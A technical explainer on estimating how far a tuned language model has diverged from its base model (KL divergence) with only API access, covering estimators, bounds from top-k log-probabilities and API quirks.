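# Measuring how far a language model has moved from its base model when only an API is available

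## What is being measured, and what can an outsider see?

A large language model writes one small piece of text at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all the possible pieces. Developers usually first train the model to predict a huge body of existing text, which produces a base model. They then tune it so that it follows instructions, pleases human raters or solves problems that a computer can check. Tuning shifts the model's probabilities, sometimes slightly and sometimes a great deal. Researchers usually measure the size of this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

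A developer has both models and can estimate the divergence at any time. Most other people can reach the tuned model only through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives text and returns a continuation. The reply often contains only text, and the base model may not be available. How much an outsider can work out depends on which quantities the calculation needs.

### From logits to a sampled token

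A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token and a longer word several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation" splitting into "com", "put" and "ation". Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding a positive number to one logit raises that token's probability and lowers all the others. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, or "logprob" in API documentation. It is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the token's probability is 1.

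The system then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. Settings outside the model affect which token is drawn. For instance, the system divides all the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most likely token.

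An API response depends on more than the model's tuned weights. The provider may put hidden instructions before the user's text, fix the temperature, or generate several candidates and return only one. An OpenAI completions endpoint lets users request this last step, generating up to 20 completions on the server and returning the one with the highest log-probability per token. In this report, the served model, q, is the whole system that answers requests, including the weights and any of these steps. The base model is p.

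A figure for KL divergence means little unless the reference model is named, because "base" can refer to different models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured divergence from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses written by people. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, also place supervised fine-tuning before the starting point. Such divergences leave out any movement the fine-tuning caused, so they are not comparable with a divergence from the purely pretrained model.

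### The divergence and its direction

Suppose that after some prompt only four tokens are possible, A, B, C and D, with these probabilities:

| Token | p | log p | q | log q | q/p | log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.80 | −0.223 | 1.60 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.15 | −1.897 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| C | 0.15 | −1.897 | 0.04 | −3.219 | 0.27 | −1.322 |
| D | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.20 | −1.609 |

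Tuning has made A more likely and everything else less so. The column q/p holds the likelihood ratio of each token, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over tokens drawn from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(token) × log [q(token) / p(token)]

In this example, the divergence is 0.80 × 0.470 − 0.15 × 0.693 − 0.04 × 1.322 − 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.203 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Three of the four log ratios are negative, but their weighted average is positive. The divergence is always positive unless the two distributions are identical, when it is zero.

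The order of p and q matters. KL(p‖q) averages over tokens drawn from the base model and comes to 0.252. It is large when the served model has nearly stopped producing tokens that were common before, whereas KL(q‖p) is large when the served model often produces tokens that the base model would rarely produce. In the extreme case of temperature zero, the served model always outputs A, so KL(q‖p) is log(1/0.50), or 0.693 nats, while KL(p‖q) is infinite because the base model still produces B, C and D. Many served systems cut off unlikely tokens, which makes KL(p‖q) infinite regardless of the tuning. KL(q‖p) stays finite, and it averages over samples from the served model, which an outsider can query.

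The labels "forward" and "reverse" do not distinguish the two directions, because papers use them inconsistently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "forward" for the divergence of the tuned model from the base model, while *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for the opposite direction. Some papers also swap the letters p and q. The safe way to identify the direction of any published figure is to check which model supplied the samples.

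The measured divergence also includes the effect of decoding settings. Running the base model at temperature 0.5, with no further training, changes its probabilities from p to roughly (0.685, 0.247, 0.062, 0.007). The divergence from p is then 0.099 nats, about half that in the example.

### From one token to a whole response

People care about the KL divergence over whole responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the definition sums over every possible string, an infinite set, so nobody should expect to compute it exactly for neural language models. The quantity is still manageable because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

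By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on through the end marker. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of a response is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view. The same holds for p, so the log ratio for a whole response is also a sum with one term per token. Averaging over responses from q gives

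KL(q‖p) = Σ over positions t of the average, over prefixes drawn from q, of KL(q(next token | prefix) ‖ p(next token | prefix))

A response's divergence is thus the expected sum of its per-token divergences, where the prefixes must be sampled from the served model, q. For example, consider a two-token response whose first token follows the table. If the first token is A, the two models have identical distributions for the second token; if it is B, C or D, the divergence between them is 1 nat. The served model produces a first token other than A 20% of the time, so the total is 0.203 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.403 nats. Sampling the first token from the base model, which produces a token other than A half the time, would incorrectly give 0.703 nats.

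Per-token and per-response figures can differ by a factor of hundreds, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token response. Every figure also depends on the choice of prompts, because the divergence is defined for each prompt and researchers then average over them. A model that tuning changed only on medical questions will look almost unchanged on prompts about cooking.

### Why divergence serves as a measure of optimization

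Tuning is usually meant to raise a reward, a numerical score for responses that often comes from a second model trained on human preferences. A common objective is the expected reward minus λ times KL(q‖p), where a smaller λ lets the model move further from the base model. The exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by e to the power of reward/λ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start from this solution and prove that the reward gained at the optimum equals λ times the sum of the divergences in both directions. In the four-token example, q would be the exact optimum for a reward of 0.470λ on A, −0.693λ on B, and so on down the last column of the table, and the gain would be 0.203λ + 0.252λ = 0.455λ.

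Developers also watch the divergence during training because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support treating divergence as an amount of optimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimized language models against the imitations. As divergence grew, the score from the original reward model rose and then fell. For a given method of optimization, the curve followed a simple function of the square root of the divergence. For one method, a curve fitted to data up to about 6 nats also predicted the results at about 10 nats. Language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest scores from the original reward model at almost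 the same divergence.

That regularity did not carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights step by step towards higher reward, produced far more divergence than picking the best of several samples. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. A change unrelated to the reward still adds divergence, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding few nats. Divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, regardless of what the movement achieved. Inferring the amount of optimization from it is safer when the method is known.

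Nats mean little to most readers, so a yardstick helps. In best-of-n sampling a system draws n responses from the base model, scores each with the reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. No weights change, yet the distribution of what comes out does. Its divergence from the base model is at most

ln n − (n−1)/n

To derive the formula, we rank all possible responses by reward and give each its percentile u, between 0 and 1. For a single draw, u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also its likelihood ratio against a single draw. The average logarithm of that ratio is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. For the highest draw, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100, and about 10 for n = 60,000. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so once n is large, each further nat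 takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

For years papers quoted the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Suppose the model's output is a fair coin flip and heads scores higher than tails. The best of ten flips is almost always heads, but even a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from a fair one. The true divergence can't exceed that for any n, while the formula keeps growing. The gap arises because outputs repeat, and once several of the n samples are identical, drawing more adds little. If no single response has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 10 and no response likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0002 nats. The bound is practically exact for long free-form answers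 but can be far too high for yes-or-no answers.

In the four-token example, with A scoring highest and D lowest, the better of two draws from p has probabilities (0.75, 0.21, 0.0375, 0.0025). Its divergence from p is 0.170 nats, a little under the bound of 0.193. The served model's divergence of 0.203 nats is therefore slightly more than choosing between two drafts would produce. On two tasks, safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each divergence, while three widely used training methods fell well short. A model that training has moved by 1.40 nats may therefore have gained less reward than it would have from best-of-10, and is unlikely to have gained much more.

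The direction of the KL divergence also matters under best-of-n. The bound for KL(p‖q) is n − 1 − ln n, which is 6.70 nats for n = 10, nearly five times the 1.40 nats in the other direction. Anyone who sets an optimization budget, a stated upper limit on how far a served model may diverge from its base model, has to say which divergence it limits.

### The kinds of access

Discussions of outside testing often sort access into three levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls them black-box (send prompts and read outputs), grey-box (limited sight of the internals) and white-box (full access), and notes that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. This scheme is too coarse for measuring divergence. Its grey-box level groups log-probabilities with fine-tuning and access to the network's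 activations, though an outsider may well have one of these without the others. It also describes access to a single model, while divergence is measured between two. Bucknall and Trager come closer to what is needed by separately listing access to "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or tuning.

It is better to treat each ability separately. At minimum, an outsider can collect as many text responses to prompts as the budget allows. Some APIs also return the log-probability of each token they generate. Some return top-k log-probabilities, which cover the k most likely tokens at each position, and some accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents all three as separate options, with k up to 20 and biases from −100 to 100, and notes that support varies by model. In a test of OpenRouter, a service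 that passes requests on to many providers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, with lists of 5 to 20 tokens.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an API that adds the user's bias to the logits, applies the softmax, and then returns the log-probabilities of the top k tokens. A bias can therefore bring a token into the list that would otherwise never appear there, but the returned log-probabilities are those of the altered distribution.

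Continuing a supplied prefix is a separate ability, in which the outsider writes the opening of a response and the model continues it as though it had written that opening itself. Pasting the same words into a question does not have this effect, because the model treats them as someone else's text and begins a new reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* documented the feature for its Claude models, but cormierjohn's user report, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, quotes an error message indicating that a later Claude model does not support it.

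Scoring access also lets an outsider submit a complete text and get back the log-probability of every token in it. This takes little compute because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, one pass through the network yields the log-probabilities at all positions of an existing text. Common software for running models has the function built in, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* recommends one of its options for scoring how likely an input is. An outsider who has the weights can do all of this without anyone's permission. A setting in vLLM's *sampling params*, for example, returns log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

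Each ability is worth something different depending on whether it exists for the served model or for the base model:

| Ability | For the served model, q | For the base model, p |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The right samples, with no probabilities attached | Samples for comparison, but not the ones KL(q‖p) averages over |
| Log-probability of each generated token | A sample and its log q in one request | log p for the base model's own outputs only |
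| Top-k log-probabilities | The leading alternatives at each position | The same, along the base model's own outputs |
| Logit bias | A way to bring a chosen token into the list | The same |
| Continuing a supplied prefix | The next token at a point the outsider chooses | A way to place p at a point that q's response has reached |
| Scoring access | log q for any text | log p for q's responses |
| Weights | Everything above, if the hidden instructions and settings are also known | Everything above |

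An outsider needs different kinds of access to the served model q and the base model. For q, the log-probability of each generated token is enough, provided that it describes the system that actually chose the output. For the base model, log-probabilities of its own generated tokens are nearly useless, because the comparison requires its log-probabilities for q's responses. Getting those requires scoring access, or imitating it by feeding the base model q's response one prefix at a time, which works only when the next token appears in the list of likely tokens the API returns.

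Estimating KL(q‖p) requires samples from q and, for each sample, both log q and log p. In the four-token example, the average of −log p over tokens from q, called the cross-entropy, is 0.841 nats. The average of −log q over the same tokens, which is the entropy of q, is 0.638 nats. The divergence is the difference, 0.203 nats, so it cannot be computed from either average alone.

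## How is the divergence estimated when both models can score the text?

The choice of estimator matters even in the best case, where someone has the weights of both models, as the developer does. Some estimators need far more responses than others to reach the same precision, and one popular formula can converge to a wrong value with no visible sign of error.

### The plain estimate

The definition of KL(q‖p) already contains a recipe, which statisticians call a Monte Carlo estimate:

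1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Have q write one or more responses to each prompt.
3. Add up log q over the tokens of each response, then run the same tokens through p and add up log p.
4. Subtract the total for p from the total for q, and average over responses and prompts.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on tuning language models, gives the same procedure for measuring divergence in practice.

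The estimate is unbiased, so it averages out to the true divergence over many runs, but a single run can be well off. If ten draws from the four-token example give eight A's, one B and one C, the average log ratio is 0.175 nats, near the true divergence of 0.203. Ten draws with six A's, three B's and one D give −0.087 nats, even though a divergence can't be negative. The log ratio of a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.551 nats, 2.7 times the true divergence. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to a tenth of the true divergence takes about 740 draws.

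### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that use the same samples and the same two log-probabilities. Write r for p/q, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, at the sampled output. The plain estimate averages k1 = −log r. The alternatives are k2 = ½(log r)² and k3 = (r − 1) − log r. In the four-token example they take these values:

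| Token | q | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.15 | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.04 | 3.75 | −1.322 | 0.874 | 1.428 |
| D | 0.01 | 5.00 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average over q | | 1.00 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.203 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.85 | 0.551 | 0.190 | 0.345 |

Neither k2 nor k3 is ever negative, and both vary less than k1. However, k2 is biased, and here it averages 15% too low regardless of the number of samples. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This introduces no bias, because the average of r over samples from q is the sum of q × p/q, which is the sum of p, which is 1, so r − 1 averages zero. The added term, which statisticians call a control variate, also tends to be high when k1 is low, so the two partly cancel.

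Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. At 0.5 nats, k2's bias rose to 25%, and k3's advantage over k1 shrank, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2 times the true value. k2 can still be more accurate when there are few samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that k2 and k3 both had lower error than k1 at small sample sizes, but k2 fell behind at large ones. In the four-token example, k2's total error is smaller than k3's up to about 87 draws.

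The estimate is unbiased for any weight on r − 1. In the four-token example, the best weight is 0.63, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.135. But the best weight depends on p and q, so one has to estimate it from a pilot sample. Schulman chose a weight of 1 for convenience and because it guarantees a positive result.

Developers also use these formulas in training. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that k3 gives biased gradients in training even though its value is unbiased. The gradient bias doesn't affect someone who only wants to measure the divergence, but a figure from a developer's training log should be labeled with the formula used.

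### Where k3 goes wrong

On actual language models, k3 has done much worse than its results on bell curves suggested. Amini and colleagues tuned a small model, GPT-2, that already wrote film reviews to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts from the tuned model. The plain estimator gave a divergence of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one response per prompt. k3, computed on whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Choosing the weight from a pilot sample fixed this but was no better than using the plain estimator.

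A response with a log ratio of 6.76 has an r of about 0.001, so its k3 is 5.76, one nat too low. The average makes up the difference only if the sample includes enough responses that the tuned model hardly ever writes but that are much more likely under the reference model, such as a hostile review. A sample may contain too few of them. Amini and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to numerical instability in computing r, but they do attribute the enormous variance to those same rare responses.

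Applying k3 to each token and adding the results is much safer, since the ratio for a single token is usually moderate. By the chain rule, the sum is still unbiased. PyTorch offers k3 in this per-token form.

Even then, k3 is unbiased only if q gives some probability to everything that p can produce. If q cuts off some tokens, r averages less than 1, and k3 is too low on average by the probability that p gives to those tokens. In the four-token example at temperature zero, k1 returns the true 0.693 nats on every draw, whereas k3 always returns (0.5 − 1) + 0.693 = 0.193, so the spread of its estimates doesn't reveal the error.

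The samples must also come from the right model. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 still gives a nonnegative number on tokens from any other source, but that number estimates neither direction of the divergence. In the four-token example, k3 averages 0.473 nats on tokens mistakenly drawn from p, which looks reasonable but is wrong for both directions. The mistake is easier to notice with k1, which averages −0.252 nats, because a divergence cannot be negative.

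The same thing happens with real models. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The difference in log-probability had a tail of large positive values on text from the trained models and a tail of large negative values on text from the base models. Measures that ignore the sign looked nearly identical on both. Because k1 keeps the sign, it is worth computing alongside k3, even when the final figure uses only k3.

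### Replacing a draw with its average

Both k1 and k3 use only the token sampled from q at each position, but with the weights one can compute the whole next-token distribution. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that still takes its prefixes from sampled responses but replaces each sampled token's log ratio with the exact divergence at that position.

The estimator is called Rao-Blackwellized, after a theorem about reducing variance by averaging out part of the randomness. For a one-token response, the result is exact, at 0.203 nats. For longer responses, the prefixes still vary from sample to sample, so some sampling error remains. The estimate is never negative, because every term is a true divergence.

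In the film-review experiment, the new estimator also gave 6.76 nats but lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. That roughly halves the variance, so the plain method would need about twice as many responses to be as precise. The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the models, which already produce the full distributions.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator also gave better results in training. Amini and colleagues tuned 18 models with each estimator. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were tuned with the Rao-Blackwellized one.

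Averaging over the draw of a token never raises the variance of that token's own term. Amini and colleagues state the same guarantee for whole responses, but there it can fail, because errors at different positions sometimes cancel in the plain estimate. This can happen in the two-token example from the previous section, where the models agree about the second token after an A and differ by 1 nat after B, C or D. If q always writes one particular token in those three branches, and p gives that token probability 0.368, the log ratio there is always 1. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is then 0.203 after an A and 1.203 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The plain estimate takes the values 0.470, 0.307, −0.322 and −0.609, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Both average 0.403. The plain estimate varies less because the negative log ratios of B, C and D offset the extra nat that follows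 them, and the Rao-Blackwellized version removes that offset. The film-review results suggest that such cases are not typical, but computing both estimates and comparing their spread takes little extra work.

### What an outsider can do when the base model is open

If q is behind an API and anyone can download p, an outsider can score text with p locally. The plain estimate then needs only an accurate log-probability from q for each token it generates. The API doesn't have to score supplied text, list alternative tokens or accept a logit bias. The outsider sends a prompt, runs the returned tokens through p, and subtracts p's log-probabilities from q's.

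The per-token form of k3 also works, since it uses the same two numbers. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator cannot be computed, because it needs q's whole distribution at each position and a top-k list contains only part of it.

Both models must split the text into the same tokens, which they normally do when one was tuned from the other. The estimate must also include the log-probability of the end marker, or it will miss part of tuning's effect on response length. The outsider also has to decide what text to give p before the response. A chat model's input wraps the user's words in special markers that may have been rare in the base model's training data. The outsider can give p the same markers or a plain-text version, which defines a different reference distribution. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting estimates are not comparable.

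The estimate does not need a large number of responses. The deviation of 0.16 in the film-review experiment appears to be for an average over 512 prompts, which would make the standard deviation for a single response about 3.6 nats. The standard error of the estimate would then be about 0.36 nats with 100 responses and 0.1 nats with 1,300. Longer responses will usually vary more.

Estimating the opposite direction, KL(p‖q), requires scoring access to q, because it needs log q for text that p generated. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) estimated this divergence in nats per token, with full access to both models. The base model generated solutions to mathematics problems, and the trained models then scored them.

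Estimating KL(p‖q) for long responses requires scoring access to q. Schulman's note gives a formula, r log r − (r − 1), that estimates KL(p‖q) from samples of q, and in the four-token example it correctly averages 0.252 nats. But over a whole response, r is a product of hundreds of ratios, and the average comes to depend on responses that p would often write and q almost never does, which a sample of realistic size won't contain. If q has cut off some tokens entirely, the true KL(p‖q) is infinite, but the formula still returns finite numbers.

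### A published scale, and why it measures something else

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt at a general scale for judging whether a divergence such as 6.76 nats is large. Across 66 fine-tuned models, the median divergence from the model each came from was 0.40 bits per byte of text. The median was 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type, such as two Llama 3 variants, and 2.2 for random pairs across all types. Models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining were about 0.1 apart.

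*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates the divergence by having every model score the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The passages average 972 bytes, and the models generate no text themselves. For each pair of models, the estimated divergence is half the variance, across passages, of the difference between their log-probabilities.

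Half the variance of the log ratio is closely related to k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that the average of k2 is this half-variance plus half the squared divergence, and the squared term hardly matters when the models are close. The half-variance approximation therefore suits models that differ little from each other, and its proof also requires both to be close to the distribution that produced the passages. The approximation treats the two models symmetrically, so it cannot distinguish KL(q‖p) from KL(p‖q).

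Its great advantage is cost. Each model scores the passages once, after which anyone can compare it with a thousand others.

The absolute numbers should be treated with caution. A divergence of 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats for a passage of average length, or roughly 1.1 nats per token at four bytes per token, whereas the film-review model differed from its reference by only 6.76 nats over an entire response. It is also odd that 8-bit quantization, a compression step meant to leave a model's behaviour nearly unchanged, had a higher median (0.44) than fine-tuning, though the two were measured on different sets of models.

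One likely reason for the large values is that models differ systematically by kind of text. If tuning makes code slightly less likely throughout and prose slightly more likely, the gap grows in proportion to a passage's length. The variance then grows with the square of the length, while the true divergence grows only in proportion to the length.

Tests of the method support its ranking of divergences more than its estimates of their size. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the variance-style measure had a correlation of 0.89 across passages with the exact token-by-token divergence. For pairs drawn from 287 models, the correlation was 0.90, but this was with a proxy because the exact divergence was too hard to compute. Kishino and colleagues found that a fresh sample of passages from the Pile gave almost the same results for checkpoints of one model, but they did not test other kinds of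 text.

A divergence measured on the model's own responses could be very different. Tuning that changes how a model answers users may barely affect its scores on web pages and scientific abstracts. It can also make the model worse at predicting old source code that no user asks for, while barely changing its responses. The scale is still useful for judging whether two models are related, but it should not be used to convert an optimization budget into nats per response. An API that returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens also cannot supply the data the scale requires.

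### Divergence in recent reinforcement-learned models

Several recent papers have measured divergence on text that tuned models wrote themselves, mostly in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained this way. They ran both models in each pair over the trained model's solutions to math problems and computed the divergence in both directions at every position. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

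Much of the early peak came from a change in how responses open. Training raised the probability of one particular opening, built around the word "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo. In Qwen an opening with "Alright" went from 0.04 to 0.58. These figures alone put a floor under the divergence, because sorting all responses into two groups, those with the opening and those without, can only reduce it. For Olmo the floor is

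0.65 × log(0.65/0.14) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.86) = 0.68 nats

and for Qwen it is 1.20 nats, which happens to be the upper bound for best-of-8 sampling. The effect on behaviour can be large: forcing the opening on the untrained Olmo raised its accuracy from 42% to 78%, against 75% for the trained version.

The divergence per token can peak at the start of a response even if most of the total comes later. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a trained version of Qwen3-4B whose responses to competition problems averaged about 6,500 tokens. Over that length, even 0.001 nats per token would add up to 6.5 nats, several times the floor for either opening. The paper used a simpler measure than a divergence. The base model wrote the response, and the trained model's preferred token was used wherever the two models' preferences differed. They differed at about 4% of positions,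 or roughly 250 times per response, and using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing only the opening word recovered 35%.

The share of positions where a model diverges from its base depends on the training method. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with their base. More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence with one method, and more than 98% with another that constrained the model more tightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The paper used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, at any position. This bound keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, but summing the values over a response does not give its KL divergence.

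Other comparisons also find that supervised fine-tuning tends to move a model further than reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods to train Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. The supervised versions had much larger KL divergences from the base, including on non-mathematical tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same ordering in KL(p‖q) when the two methods performed similarly on the new task. Measuring divergence from a supervised fine-tuned reference instead of the base may therefore leave out the larger part of the movement.

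When responses are long and differences per token are small, numerical error matters even for someone who has all the weights. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* reports a check in which a newly added component should have left a 35-billion-parameter model unchanged. The log-probabilities still differed by a mean absolute value of 0.0034 nats per token, above the paper's preset limit of 0.001. Over a 6,500-token response, errors of that size would total 22 nats if they all had the same sign, though random errors would largely cancel.

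## What do the top few log-probabilities add, and how noisy are they?

When the base model is open, the log-probability of each generated token is enough to estimate KL(q‖p). APIs that return this number often also list the most likely alternatives at each position. An outsider can use the list to bound the divergence at each position and make the estimate less noisy. Both uses depend on how accurate the reported numbers are.

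### Bounds from a partial list

Suppose an API returns the top two log-probabilities in the four-token example. The outsider learns that q gives 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B, so C and D share the remaining 0.05 in unknown proportions. The outsider can run p locally to get all four of its probabilities.

Merging C and D into a single category, "rest", gives it probability 0.05 under q and 0.20 under p. The divergence over the three categories is

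0.80 × 0.470 − 0.15 × 0.693 + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.20) = 0.203 nats

The true divergence can't be lower than this, because merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. The same rule, called the data-processing inequality, justified the floors for Olmo and Qwen in the previous section. Here, merging C and D only lowers the divergence from 0.2031 to 0.2027, because p and q divide the remaining probability between them in similar proportions.

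*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) calls the merged category a "tail bucket" and contrasts it with another common treatment, which drops the unlisted tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the example, rescaling gives 0.114 nats, little more than half the true value. Rescaling can also give too high a value, so it provides neither a lower nor an upper bound.

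For an upper bound, the outsider assumes that q puts all of its unseen 0.05 on the unseen token that is least likely under p, which is the worst case. That token is D, with a base probability of 0.05, so the last term becomes 0.05 × log(0.05/0.05) = 0 and the total rises to 0.272. The divergence is therefore between 0.203 and 0.272 nats.

The gap between the bounds is q's unseen probability times the logarithm of a ratio: p's total probability for the unseen tokens, divided by its probability for the least likely of them. With four tokens that ratio is only 4. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and some have almost no chance of appearing. If both models give 1% to unlisted tokens, and the least likely has a base probability of e^−30, the gap is

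0.01 × log(0.01/e^−30) = 0.25 nats per token

or 127 nats over a 500-token response. An upper bound this loose is useless when a divergence like the film-review model's is only 6.76 nats.

Real lists suggest these assumptions are not extreme. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the top 20 tokens at each position of a generated poem. At one position, in the middle of a word, the twentieth token had a log-probability of −30.25, and every token outside the list was at least as unlikely. At another, where many words could have followed, the 20 listed probabilities added up to about 94.5%, which leaves about 5.5% unseen.

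The list also limits how likely an unlisted token can be, since it can't be more likely than the last token listed. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used this limit to score survey answers missing from an API's list, assigning each the smaller of the unseen mass and the lowest listed probability. At the position with 5.5% unseen, the lowest listed probability is 0.3%, so q must spread the unseen mass over at least 18 tokens. If all 18 have a base probability of e^−30, the most they can add falls from 1.5 nats to 1.3, which is still far too much.

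Entropy has a milder version of the problem. *AdaKP* (2026), which estimates entropy from truncated lists, calculates that 5% unseen mass in a vocabulary of 150,000 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 nats, which is larger than the differences being ranked. Entropy is highest when the unseen mass is spread evenly, so the size of the vocabulary limits the error. The divergence has no such limit, because a single token can have an arbitrarily small base probability. If the base model is also behind an API that returns only a short list, the outsider doesn't know that probability, and there is no finite upper bound. The lower bound still holds, as long as "rest" includes every token missing from either list.

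### The generated token needs no tail correction

The plain estimate from the previous section avoids this problem. Its average includes unlikely tokens as often as q produces them, using each token's own log q and log p, so it is unbiased without any assumption about the tail.

It can also rule out the worst case behind the upper bound. If q gave 1% to a token with a base probability of e^−30 at every position, a 500-token response would contain about five such tokens, each with a log ratio of 25. An outsider who finds none in a hundred responses can dismiss that case.

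The list still helps because the outsider can replace part of the sampling with an exact calculation. The outsider sums q × log(q/p) over the listed tokens, then adds the sampled token's log ratio only if that token is not on the list. With k = 2 in the four-token example, the average stays at 0.203 nats but the standard deviation falls from 0.551 to 0.302, so the same precision takes less than a third as many draws. If the API accepts a logit bias, the outsider may also be able to recover the probabilities of the unlisted tokens.

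All this assumes that the API reports the generated token's log-probability even when the token is unlikely. According to OpenAI's documentation, its API does so only for the 20 most likely tokens. For any other token, it returns −9999. In the forum poem, one of the 20 tokens shown received this value, the word "are" at the position with 5.5% unseen mass. If −9999 were treated as a real log-probability, one such value in a hundred responses would lower the average by 100 nats per response. Leaving those tokens out also gives the wrong result. In the four-token example with k = 2, averaging only the draws of A and B gives 0.286 nats.

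The outsider can do better by computing two averages. The lower one gives each unlisted token the log ratio of the whole "rest" category, which yields 0.203 nats. The upper one replaces the missing log q with the highest value the list allows and keeps the token's actual log p. In the example this averages 0.228 nats, a much tighter upper bound than 0.272, because it uses the base probabilities of the tokens that q generated instead of the lowest one in the vocabulary. Both averages still have sampling error, but the range no longer depends on a hypothetical token with probability e^−30.

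### Why identical requests return different values

An API can return different log-probabilities for the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total.

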